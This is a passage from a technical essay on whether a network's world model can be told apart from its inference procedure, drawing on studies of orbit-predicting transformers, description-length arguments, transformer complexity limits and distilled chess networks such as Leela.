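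The evidence on people is better for the first kind of flexibility than for the second. Many classic experiments on combining two senses are of limited use, since the participants had practised combining them all their lives. But in one visual search experiment, people adjusted their eye movements almost optimally to widely different lighting conditions, which would be hard to do with a separate stored rule for each condition. To test for the second, fully Bayesian kind, an experimenter should reveal which item matters only after the picture has disappeared. Koblinger and colleagues knew of only two suitable studies. Both supported the idea that people represent uncertainty about several items at once, but each tested the items one by one, so neither shows that people represent how the items depend on one another. The experimenter also can't know every hidden cause in a participant's model,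 so can't rule out that the participant tracks uncertainty about only some of them.

### Errors that depend on practice

A network's mistakes can also help show whether its inference is exact or amortised. If a network does exact inference on a model it has already learned, more training on one kind of question shouldn't make its other answers worse. An amortised network tends to be most accurate on the questions it was trained on most. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant describe a network with two hidden units that behaves this way.

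However, practice usually changes both how a network does inference and what it knows about the world. To separate these effects, one could train two networks on cases drawn from Model 1, usually hiding the second feature from one network and usually showing it to the other. If each network were more accurate on the questions it had practised, this would look like a difference in inference.

A network's outputs sometimes rule out the explanation that it does exact inference on its own slightly wrong model. With the first feature present and the second unchecked, the probability of C = 1 has to be a weighted average of the probabilities for the two complete cases, 1/2 and 16/17. A network that gave 1/2 and 16/17 for those cases but 0.45 with the second feature unchecked would contradict every joint distribution over the class and the two features.

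The 0.45 can still be reconciled with exact inference by treating "not seen" as a third value of the feature. Perhaps doctors skip the second test when a patient looks healthy, so a missing result is evidence against C = 1. But a model of this kind would fit any other answer equally well, for the same reason that an elaborate enough model fits any network. The incoherence counts against exact inference only if we know that the missing result is not evidence about C, as the designer of an experiment usually does.

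Koblinger and colleagues also describe a shortcut in which a system treats its own earlier guess as an observation. In Model 1, a patient with the first feature has the second with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Someone who has just answered "C = 1" and treats that answer as certain will say 0.80. Koblinger and colleagues cite evidence that people do something similar, since an earlier decision about what they saw biases their later estimates of the same thing. If the error appears only after someone is asked about C, a fixed model with exact inference can't explain it.

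### From orbits to forces

Physics provides sharper tests because the candidate models are precise. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) uses a planet moving in a circle of radius 1. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the planet's acceleration towards the centre is 1. If the force instead grows in proportion to distance, like that of a spring, the acceleration can also be 1. The orbit is then identical, so no amount of data from it can separate the two laws.

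If the planet is now released from rest at radius 2, the spring law gives it an acceleration of 2 and inverse-square gravity gives it ¼. After 0.4 time units, the planet is at radius 1.84 under the spring law and 1.98 under gravity. It reaches the centre after about 1.57 units under the spring law and 3.14 under gravity.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to a transformer with 109 million parameters. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new systems were very accurate, with a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that from assuming each planet stays where it is.

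Vafa and colleagues then *fine-tuned* the network to predict the force between a planet and its star, which means they continued its training on this new task. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1% of the positions in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other positions were poor. An "oracle" that received the true masses, velocities and relative positions did well by comparing each case with the two most similar cases where the force was known.

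To find out what law the network had in effect learned, they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of systems. They then ran a program that searches for a short formula to match the network's predictions. They did this for five samples of test data and got five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

The first of these doesn't depend on distance at all. With the oracle's predictions, the program found Newton's law all five times.

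Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. I would be a little more careful, because the five samples are random draws of 1,000 predictions from one fine-tuned network. If those predictions follow no simple law, a search for a short formula may well return a different one each time. The oracle shows that the search program works when there is a law to find, so the results are good evidence that the fine-tuned network's predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the network had five laws of its own.

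#### Inductive-bias probes

The force test is one case of a more general method, the *inductive-bias probe*. A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well. To probe it, researchers construct many small datasets whose answers depend only on the state in a proposed model, fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each, and compare the copies. Two inputs that correspond to the same state should get the same answer from any given copy, while two that correspond to different states should often get different answers.

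For orbits, Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, and the copies' predictions matched Newtonian states poorly. They also tested Othello, a board game in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and scored the networks on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for consistency on the same board, and one fine-tuned from random weights scored 0.71. For distinguishing different boards, the first scored 0.62 and the second 0.84.

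The same paper contains a result that counts against reading this as a clear failure. In predicting which player has more tiles, the transformer trained on games reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch. The answer depends only on the board, so training on games must have given the network something useful about boards. Random labels may not be a good way to reveal it, because they are unrelated to the number of tiles or any other natural property of a board.

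Vafa and colleagues suggest that the network groups boards by which moves are legal next. Copies of the network distinguished different boards less well when the boards had the same legal moves (0.46) than when they didn't (0.62). When the researchers fine-tuned networks to draw the board, the drawing was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real board. Grouping boards this way would be a coarser model of Othello than the real one. By contrast, the small transformer that Shai and colleagues studied kept states apart even when the prediction for the next bit was the same.

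### What fine-tuning changes

The main objection to these tests is that fine-tuning changes the weights, so the network that predicts forces is no longer the network that predicted orbits. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, which takes a dataset and returns a function, and say they are not studying a fixed network. Their result describes what the original weights become after up to 10,000 steps of further training.

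Two networks that compute the same function can come to compute different functions after the same training. In the one-layer sensor network, doubling the input weight and bias of the unit that responds to positive readings, and halving its output weight, leaves the function unchanged. But after one small training step on a reading of 2, with the same error and learning rate, the rescaled network's output at 2 moves about 64% further than the original's. Fine-tuning can't separate Model 1 from Model 2 in the logistic unit, because there is only one set of weights to start from.

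A network can also fail to apply a model that it has. Without changing any weights, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor, even though the training text of such networks contains plenty of physics. But the researchers labelled the forces "outcomes" in the prompt and gave no hint of what they were, so the networks may have known Newton's law but failed to recognise that it applied.

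#### Replies to the orbit study

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and argue that fine-tuning destroyed what the network had learned. The representations in its deeper layers changed drastically. The fine-tuned network dropped quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and radius, and relied on constants such as mass. Instead of fine-tuning, the researchers freeze the network, fit a single linear readout to its activations, and test the readout on systems outside the range of the training data. Across their tests on orbits and fluids, these readouts reached correlations above 0.90 with the true quantities, whereas fine-tuning could reduce the correlation to about 0.05.

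Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have already learned something it hadn't. Networks trained on a simulated supernova predicted its next state poorly, and linear readouts of the internal energy failed. Full fine-tuning reduced the average error to about 18%, though the spread was as large as the average. The networks probably learned something new from the labels. A linear readout has less capacity to learn from the labels, but it shows only that the information is present.

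In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way Vafa's network receives positions. Each coordinate falls into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin starts with its own random list of numbers, so the network has to learn which bins are close together. In the released network, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map can't compute distances, let alone forces. This explanation is incomplete, because the same network predicts positions very precisely. Its later layers must recover the fine detail, perhaps in a non-linear form, which Liu and colleagues allow for.

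They went on to train new transformers that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added to the past positions so that small errors wouldn't build up. The model the network seemed to learn then depended on how many past positions it could see:

| | Sees 100 positions | Sees 2 positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear readout of the force (R²) | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |
| Linear readout of the shape of the ellipse (R²) | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |

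Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian because it seems to fit an ellipse to past positions and continue along it. They call the second network Newtonian. The Keplerian network made more accurate long-range predictions.

The Newtonian result is less surprising than it looks. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

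The acceleration is therefore roughly a weighted sum of the network's two inputs and its output, and the force is the acceleration times the planet's mass. A network that predicts well from two positions has most of what a linear readout needs. The ellipse result is harder to explain this way, because the shape of an ellipse isn't a weighted sum of positions. Also, since every star in this dataset pulls equally hard, two successive positions almost always determine the ellipse, so the network with two positions had that information but didn't represent it as clearly.

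If the Keplerian reading is right, Vafa's test could fail a network that has a good model other than the one the researchers were looking for. Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, compares such a network to someone who predicts a ball's flight by extending a parabola, without knowing Newton's equations. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can only test for a model specified in advance.

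Fine-tuning is still useful for comparing networks. If two networks get the same fine-tuning and end up different, the difference must come from what they had before or from chance. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) compares networks this way, giving each the same budget, and scores how well the predicted force arrows point in the right direction (1 is perfect). In three tests on Earth's orbit, networks with ordinary next-token training scored 0.56, 0.26 and 0.40. Adding a form of temporal training called TDV raised the scores to 0.86, 0.78 and 0.79. These figures come from a single random seed, and the researchers chose Earth as their illustration after the fact, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

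#### A test without fine-tuning

One could avoid the objection by changing the input instead of the weights. Suppose the network is given 50 positions of a planet on one elliptical orbit, then a few more after something has knocked the planet onto another. A network that computes the force from the latest positions should follow the new ellipse at once, whereas one that fits a single ellipse to all the positions should predict a compromise between the two.

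We would learn something from this about how the network uses its past inputs, but we might still not be able to identify its model. Fitting one compromise ellipse to all the positions is poor inference if the network's model allows for collisions, but good inference if its model is a world in which nothing ever knocks a planet off course and the recorded positions are a bit noisy.

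## Whether simplicity or computing cost can pick out one pair

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. We might choose between model–inference pairs the same way. This seems to rule out the tide model, because that pair includes a lot of information about tides that doesn't contribute to the diagnosis.

The usual measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it in some fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. The results of a million coin tosses have a high K, since almost certainly no program can print them that is much shorter than one containing the full list. For a network's function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f(x) from x, and K(M, A) is the length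 of the shortest program that writes out both the model M and the inference procedure A.

### Why the fancy model never loses

Anyone who has a fitting pair can compute f by running A on M. The instruction to do so takes some fixed number of bits, c₁, so

K(f) ≤ K(M, A) + c₁.

Now take the fancy model p(x, y) = q(x) f(y|x), which fits any network, and choose a simple q, such as a fair coin toss for each bit of the input. To describe this model and the procedure that reads off its answers, we need a program for f and a few fixed instructions:

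K(fancy pair) ≤ K(f) + c₂.

Putting the two together gives

K(fancy pair) ≤ K(M, A) + c₁ + c₂.

The fancy pair is at most c₁ + c₂ bits longer than the shortest fitting pair, and neither constant depends on the network, so simplicity never clearly rules out the fancy pair.

A list with more than 10^1384 rows can have a short description, because K is the length of the shortest program that produces the list. If the shortest program for a diagnostic network's function stores a causal model and applies Bayes' rule, that program can also compute any row of the list on demand. The causal model and the list can even represent the same distribution. In the cough example, the three-number list and the causal model multiply out to the same table. K doesn't depend on how the table is written, so it can't distinguish a model that already lists the answers from one that leaves them to be computed.

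Simplicity does rule out the tide model, but only because describing the tides makes the pair's description longer. If we replace the tide model with an empty one and let the procedure compute f on its own, the pair's description length is again about K(f).

### Preferences and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) made this argument about people in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They asked whether an observer who knows everything a person would do could work out what the person wants. A policy π gives the person's action in each situation, a reward function R scores the actions, and a planner p, which includes the person's biases, turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

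Some compatible pairs are absurd. In one, the planner ignores the reward and always returns π, so the pair is compatible even if the reward is zero everywhere, meaning the person wants nothing. In another, the planner greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the complexity of such pairs is within a constant of the lowest possible for any compatible pair. Applying p to R in any compatible pair gives π, and a few short instructions then turn π into one of the absurd pairs.

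The result carries over to networks if we replace π with f, R with M and p with A. A second result, that reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and hardly affects the complexity, carries over too. For a network, we can swap "disease" and "no disease" throughout the cough table, so that 99% of patients are ill, and add an instruction to swap the labels back before applying Bayes' rule. The output for a coughing patient is still 1/12. The two models give every patient opposite labels, but their descriptions differ by only one short instruction.

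Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair most people would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones, but this claim carries over less well to trained networks. The reasonable pair has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. They offer the claim as a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. I don't find these decisive even for people, because a reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate π. For a network trained on patients simulated from a medical model, it is quite plausible that the medical model plus Bayes' rule is close to the shortest description of what the network computes, in which case the simple model and the fancy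 one roughly tie on simplicity.

This argument is compatible with simplicity being useful in physics. We could also divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in absurd ways, such as by putting the entire history into the laws. But physicists mostly use simplicity to predict what will happen, and tied pairs make the same predictions. The choice between tied pairs matters when we want to change one part and keep the rest, such as when a disease becomes more common.

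### When a few bits matter

Two pairs whose description lengths are equal up to a constant can still differ by 20 bits. That difference is small compared with a network's size, but a simplicity prior usually halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so the longer pair would be about a million times less probable.

Model 1 and Model 2 fit the same logistic unit. Model 1 uses the probabilities 1/2, 4/5 and 1/5, and Model 2 uses 289/353, 16/17 and 1/2. If we write each numerator and denominator in binary and ignore the separators, Model 1 takes 13 bits and Model 2 takes 31. The prior therefore favours Model 1 by a factor of 2^18, or about 262,000.

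So simplicity picks out one model here, but that model would be the wrong one if a programmer had calculated the unit's weights from Model 2. If nobody calculated the weights from either model, it is hard to see what makes the choice correct, since the unit contains only two weights and a bias.

The ranking can also depend on the programming language. For any two languages, an object's complexities differ by at most a constant, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that this constant can be arbitrarily large. In a contrived language, the program "0" could encode the reasonable pair, while every other pair could need a very long program.

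A reader raised a similar problem in a comment on Inverse Complexity Lab's *Is Bayesian inference subjective?*, a post that defends choosing models by how far they compress the data. The reader proposed a code that describes the complete works of Shakespeare in one bit and makes the description of every other text one bit longer. Inverse Complexity Lab replied that the length must include the decoding program, which here contains all of Shakespeare. The reader answered that some strange language would make even that program short. The reply was that such a language would need Shakespeare in its own specification, and that the difference in description length between languages doesn't grow with the data.

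That reply works for someone who keeps collecting data, because the constant eventually stops mattering. But when the inputs have a fixed size, f is a single finite object, so there may be no further data to outweigh the constant. Even if we ban languages built around the answer, description lengths in ordinary languages will still differ by a few dozen bits, which is more than the gap between Models 1 and 2.

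### Charging for running time

Since K ignores how long a program runs, perhaps we should count time as well. Leonid Levin's measure does this by adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length:

Kt = length + log₂(time).

Doubling the running time therefore adds one bit to this measure. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it and a harsher measure that adds the time itself, and find that neither rules out the absurd pairs. The planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as π. The greedy planner would normally have to run π once for every possible action to find the one that scores 1. But if it can read the reward function's source code, it can recognise this kind of reward and run π only once.

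The same shortcut works for the fancy model. Computing p(y|x) from the joint distribution normally requires dividing by a sum over all possible outputs, but a procedure that can read the model's description can find f in it and evaluate f once instead. The fancy reading then takes about as long as computing f, no matter how heavily we penalize time.

Levin's measure also penalizes slow inference surprisingly little, because it counts only the logarithm of the running time. Adding up the 2^630 possible combinations of 630 diseases would take far longer than the age of the universe, but this adds only roughly 630 bits to the measure. A network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits to write down, so a compact medical model that requires this infeasible sum would still score better than the network's own weights. If we want the measure to reflect what the network could be doing,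 we need a hard limit on time, such as the number of operations in one pass.

Charles Bennett's *logical depth* of a string is the running time of the fastest program that produces it, among those nearly as short as the shortest one. A random string is shallow because a near-shortest program can just print it. If a network's function is deep, every near-shortest description of it is slow, so a network that answers quickly must be using a longer one. This seems a fair description of amortised inference. But depth is a property of the function f, so we can't use it to determine whether the extra length went into a richer model or into shortcuts for inference.

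### Multiplying two 16-bit numbers

Suppose a network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each multiplies any two 16-bit numbers correctly. Its weights take up 40 kilobytes. A full multiplication table would have 2^32 entries of 32 bits each and take up about 17 gigabytes, roughly 430,000 times as much. Most functions with inputs and outputs of this size have no description much shorter than their table, because there are far fewer short programs than functions. Multiplication is an exception, since a program of a few hundred bits can produce every entry.

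So this network doesn't store the full table, but it might store a smaller one. People once multiplied with printed tables of quarter squares, using the identity

ab = (a + b)²/4 − (a − b)²/4.

For 7 × 5, this gives 36 − 1 = 35. The table needs only one entry for each possible sum. Rounding the quarter squares down to whole numbers doesn't change the result, because the two fractions cancel. Another method splits each number into smaller digits and looks up the products of those digits.

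| Method | Size of the stored table | Work for one product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full table | 17 gigabytes | 1 lookup |
| Quarter squares | 524 kilobytes | 2 lookups, 1 addition and 2 subtractions |
| Products of 8-bit digits | 131 kilobytes | 4 lookups, then shifts and additions |
| Products of 4-bit digits | 256 bytes | 16 lookups, then shifts and additions |
| Binary long multiplication | none | up to 16 shifts and additions |

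If the network stores its tables uncompressed, its size rules out the first three methods. The network could still be using either of the last two, and we would have to look inside the network to find out which.

The network's size doesn't rule out the fancy model either, as long as the model isn't stored as a table. For example, a few hundred bits can specify the distribution in which a and b are random 16-bit numbers and a third number is always their product. We could describe the network as storing this distribution in compact form and evaluating one entry at a time. Working out an entry may already count as inference, but the network's size doesn't settle where the model ends and inference begins.

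### Inference that one pass can't do

Computational complexity theory gives a better filter, because some kinds of inference are too hard for some kinds of network. Exact inference on arbitrary Bayesian networks is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in a large class.

Exact inference on a Bayesian network can count the solutions of a logical formula. For example, suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each letter in "(a or b) and (not-a or c)" is true, and an added variable is true exactly when the whole formula is. Four of the eight combinations make the formula true, so exact inference gives the added variable a probability of 1/2. Multiplying by 8 recovers the number of solutions. With an extra variable for each "and" and "or", the same construction works for long formulas without large tables. A fast algorithm for exact inference on every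 Bayesian network could therefore count the solutions of any such formula, and few complexity theorists believe a fast algorithm for that exists.

One pass through a transformer can do much less. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey transformers with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Without generated steps, these transformers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates can solve, where each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote. This is because a few layers of gates can compute what each transformer layer does, using majority gates for the averages in attention, and the number of transformer layers doesn't grow with the input.

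Every problem in TC⁰ has a polynomial-time algorithm. If one pass could do exact inference on any Bayesian network described in a prompt, then #P-hard problems would have polynomial-time algorithms too. Under standard assumptions they don't, so no transformer of this kind can do exact inference on every such network, and that kind of inference can't be part of a fitting pair. Unlike the ranking of short programs, this conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of programming language.

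But the filter fails in many cases. Exact inference is still fast on narrow graphs, although *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) concludes that no algorithm runs in time polynomial in the width, even on the easiest graphs. Approximate inference is sometimes easier. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) cites a randomised algorithm by Dagum and Luby for Bayesian networks without extreme conditional probabilities. And where inference has a polynomial-time algorithm, we often can't show that one pass is too weak to perform it, because Kolaitis and Sengupta list as open the question of whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time.

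These theorems also describe how the required computation grows with the input, but a diagnostic network with one fixed medical model has a finite number of possible inputs, and a large enough circuit could store all the answers. Counting operations is more useful here. A network that does ten million multiplications per pass can't be adding up 10^189 combinations of diseases, but it might be using a faster exact algorithm that nobody has thought of.

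### Writing down the steps

Language models can also generate intermediate text before answering, and each new word becomes part of the input for the next. This *chain of thought* loosens the limit. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer is still within TC⁰ if the number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. With polynomially many steps, transformers with an idealised form of attention solve exactly the problems that have polynomial-time algorithms.

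The proof uses the generated text as a record of the steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. To compute the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up the symbol the head wrote then.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that transformers can solve more problems when given even slightly more chain-of-thought steps. If r(n) is a well-behaved function that is at least the input length n, then for any ε above zero, some problems can be solved in r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not in r(n). Earlier work, which used simulations between transformers and Turing machines, showed this only for an increase from n steps to about n⁹. Le and colleagues close the gap by padding inputs with blank symbols.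 If n and n^1.01 steps were equally powerful, padding would imply that n^1.01 and n^1.02 steps were too, and so on up to n⁹, which contradicts the earlier result.

The possible pairs therefore depend on how much the network writes. With enough steps, a transformer could carry out exact message passing on a narrow Bayesian network. Under the same assumption as before, it could not perform exact inference on arbitrary Bayesian networks in polynomially many steps.

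It also matters whether the network picks its intermediate words at random. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares chain of thought with looped networks, which feed their internal states back into themselves and write only the answer. The paper assumes that some counting problems have a fast randomised approximation but no fast deterministic one. Under that assumption, chain of thought can approximate certain counts that looped networks can't, even with polynomially many loops, because random words let a network run a sampling method and the loops are deterministic. In a graph-colouring experiment, chain of thought spread its answers more evenly over the valid colourings, while the looped network repeatedly produced a smaller set of them.

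Silent loops also have an advantage, because each loop can evaluate a whole layer of a circuit, while chain of thought evaluates one gate at a time. On arithmetic expressions, Xu and Sato report 99.4% accuracy after four loops and 82.5% after 64 steps of chain of thought. So two networks that use the same amount of computation per step can be suited to different inference procedures. A single network may also use one procedure when it answers immediately and another when it can take a thousand steps, so we have to fix the number of steps before asking which pair it uses.

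Most of these results concern what some setting of the weights could do, and training may never find that setting. Kolaitis and Sengupta also point out that real transformers have a bounded context window, for example 256,000 tokens. But upper limits on what any weights can do also apply to trained weights, and those are the limits that exclude pairs.

Running time can rule out a pair, but it may leave more than one. In the three-stage sensor network, noise variances of 1 and 2 lead to the same three updates, so running time can't separate them. The first model and its procedure use a gain of 1, a variance of 1, a rate of 1/2 and a step size of 1/2. The second pair uses a gain of 1, a variance of 2, a rate of 1/4 and a step size of 1. If we count bits as we did for Models 1 and 2, and write whole numbers without a denominator, each pair takes eight bits, so the bit count can't separate them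 either.

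## Whether distillation keeps the model and changes the inference

Running time can't always distinguish between two pairs of model and inference procedure, but for a distilled network we have more evidence because we know its teacher. If the teacher got its answers by running a slow procedure on a model, perhaps the student has the same model and a faster procedure.

Board games support this reading best. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and which positions win. A chess engine combines the rules with an *evaluation*, a quick estimate of how good a position is, and searches through possible continuations for the best move. We can call the rules and the evaluation the model, and the search the inference. A network trained on the search's choices then picks a move in one forward pass. The game is still chess, so it seems natural to say that only the inference has changed.

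DeepMind's AlphaZero relies on this kind of distillation. Its network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to decide which continuations to explore, and visits the promising moves more often. Training then shifts each move's probability towards its share of the search's visits. If the network gave a move 10% and the search spent 60% of its visits there, training raises the probability towards 60%. The improved network then guides the next search.

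Iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems, has a similar cycle. A person answers a hard question with help from many copies of the current system, each working on part of the question. A new system then learns to give the combined answer directly. If distillation can replace the model, the new system might answer familiar questions as the person would and unfamiliar ones quite differently.

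### A game with counters

Suppose two players take turns removing 1, 2 or 3 counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The teacher has the rules and searches every continuation. From 20 counters there are 121,415 possible games. The search finds that a player wins by always leaving a multiple of 4. When no winning move exists, the teacher takes 1.

Two students trained on the teacher's moves for piles of 1 to 20 could learn different procedures. One divides the pile by 4 and takes the remainder, or 1 if there is no remainder. The other stores the 20 answers and takes 1 from any larger pile. On the training piles, both students' moves are consistent with the teacher's rules paired with a faster procedure, and also with a model that only lists the right move for each pile.

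With 23 counters, the teacher and the remainder student take 3, but the student with the table takes 1. So the teacher's rules predict the remainder student's move on a new pile, but not the table student's. If we don't look inside the students, the only useful meaning I can give to "same model" is that the teacher's model predicts what the student does on inputs the student wasn't trained on.

The test can be too easy when the teacher's answer is correct, since any good player takes 3 counters from a pile of 23. Suppose a second teacher has a false rule that allows taking 4 counters from piles larger than 20. It makes the same moves as the first teacher on all the training piles, so the two produce identical training data. With 24 counters, the first teacher has no winning move and takes 1, while the second takes 4, so no student can agree with both.

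In chess, it isn't clear whether the evaluation belongs to the model. In principle, the rules alone determine who wins from any position, so an evaluation is a shortcut for a search that would take too long. Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, evaluates positions with a neural network that learned from an earlier version's estimates. AlphaZero's evaluation also learned from the results of games it played using search. If we count the evaluation as part of the model, then distillation changes the model by adding the results of old searches to it. The claim that the model stays the same is clearest if the model is only the rules.

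### Stockfish in a single pass

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer to play chess without search. They took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on each legal move, which gave 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, it predicts an estimate for every legal move and plays the move with the highest one.

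In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans, but only 2299 against other programs. Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move reached 2713 against programs. The network completely solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network can't be a table of memorised positions.

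This supports the reading to some extent, since the rules and a good search predict most of the network's answers in new positions. But they also predict the answers of any other strong player. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, learns from its own search. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's policy network, the part that chooses moves, was rated 2292 without search, and their own network was rated 2299. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which describes a later Leela network, says that Ruoss and colleagues aimed to distil a search algorithm, whereas Leela's developers aim for playing strength. Two networks with different teachers can therefore be about equally strong, and their ratings don't show which teacher's model either one has.

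Some of the student's departures from Stockfish have simple causes. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network's input describes only the current position, so it can't detect an upcoming repetition. The training data also record every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in five get the same score. The network sometimes switches between winning plans without completing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a rule that lets Stockfish make some of these decisions.

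### Look-ahead inside Leela

The student may also keep some of the search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network. It has 109 million parameters in 15 layers and keeps a separate list of activations for each square of the board. They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version of Leela doesn't. The third move in these puzzles is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

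For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations of one square from the changed board into the run on the original. In layer 10, copying the activations of the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Copying those of the most important unrelated square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A simple probe could read the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

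Jenner and colleagues also found signs of the rules. They identified 22 attention heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves, out of the 360 heads that pass information between squares in the network. This comes closer to finding a model than the Sokoban study, whose probes revealed planned routes but not the rule about walls.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe for the seventh move was quite inaccurate, but it still did better than on an untrained network. The network also seems to consider alternatives, because disrupting the squares of one winning line often made it choose another. But the mechanism varies between positions, since one attention head matters a lot when the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just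 moved to, and much less otherwise. So this student seems to have learned parts of its teacher's inference along with the rules, rather than a single new procedure that works the same way in every position.

#### Solutions that the network discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, come closer to directly testing the student against the teacher. They applied the policy network's final readout to its intermediate layers to see which move it would play if it stopped early. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output was a different one.

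The researchers then ran Leela's training search on the same positions. The search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the network would have learned to play that move if these positions had come up in training. The rules and the search fail to predict what the student does on these positions. But the sample consists entirely of failures, and the network solves 88.6% of a general set of puzzles.

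The network usually plays a quiet move in these puzzles, even though most of the correct moves are checks or captures and 87.3% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice. Its look-ahead still works in these positions, but the later layers increasingly favour safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations in layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They tested one network and can't say exactly how it implements the preference for safety.

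Exact inference on a false model, in which sacrifices tend to fail, would not by itself explain the errors of Leela's network. Besides the output that chooses moves, the network has one that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this second output gives the player better chances after the correct move than after the move the network chooses. If both outputs came from exact inference on one model, the network would choose the move after which it rates the player's chances higher.

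### How closely students match their teachers

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a student gives the same answer as its teacher, or *fidelity*, separately from how often the student is right. On handwritten digits, a small student agreed with a teacher with the same architecture on over 99% of test images once it had enough examples. On a harder task with 100 classes of photographs, agreement stayed below 80%, even though the architectures again matched. With a group of five networks as the teacher, the best method reached 86% agreement.

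Even these figures overstate how much the students inherited from their teachers. If one network is right on 95% of images and another on 75%, they must agree on at least 70%, whether or not either learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues also compared each teacher with a different teacher's students, which often agreed with it nearly as much as its own students did. Much of the agreement must therefore come from both networks being right rather than from anything the student inherited.

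A shortage of examples explains only a little of the mismatch. In a smaller network, agreement was about 79% on the training images, and training almost 17 times longer raised it only to 83.3%. The student had the same architecture as the teacher, so weights that matched the teacher perfectly existed, but training didn't find them. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the student started 37.5% of the way from random weights to the teacher's final weights, but starting 25% of the way wasn't enough. Giving the student the teacher's *initial* weights made no difference to agreement on test images, which was 77.1% with them and 77.2% without.

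#### Right answers for other reasons

A student can also match its teacher throughout training while using different information. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues count a transfer as successful only if the student and teacher still agree when only one feature of the input is changed.

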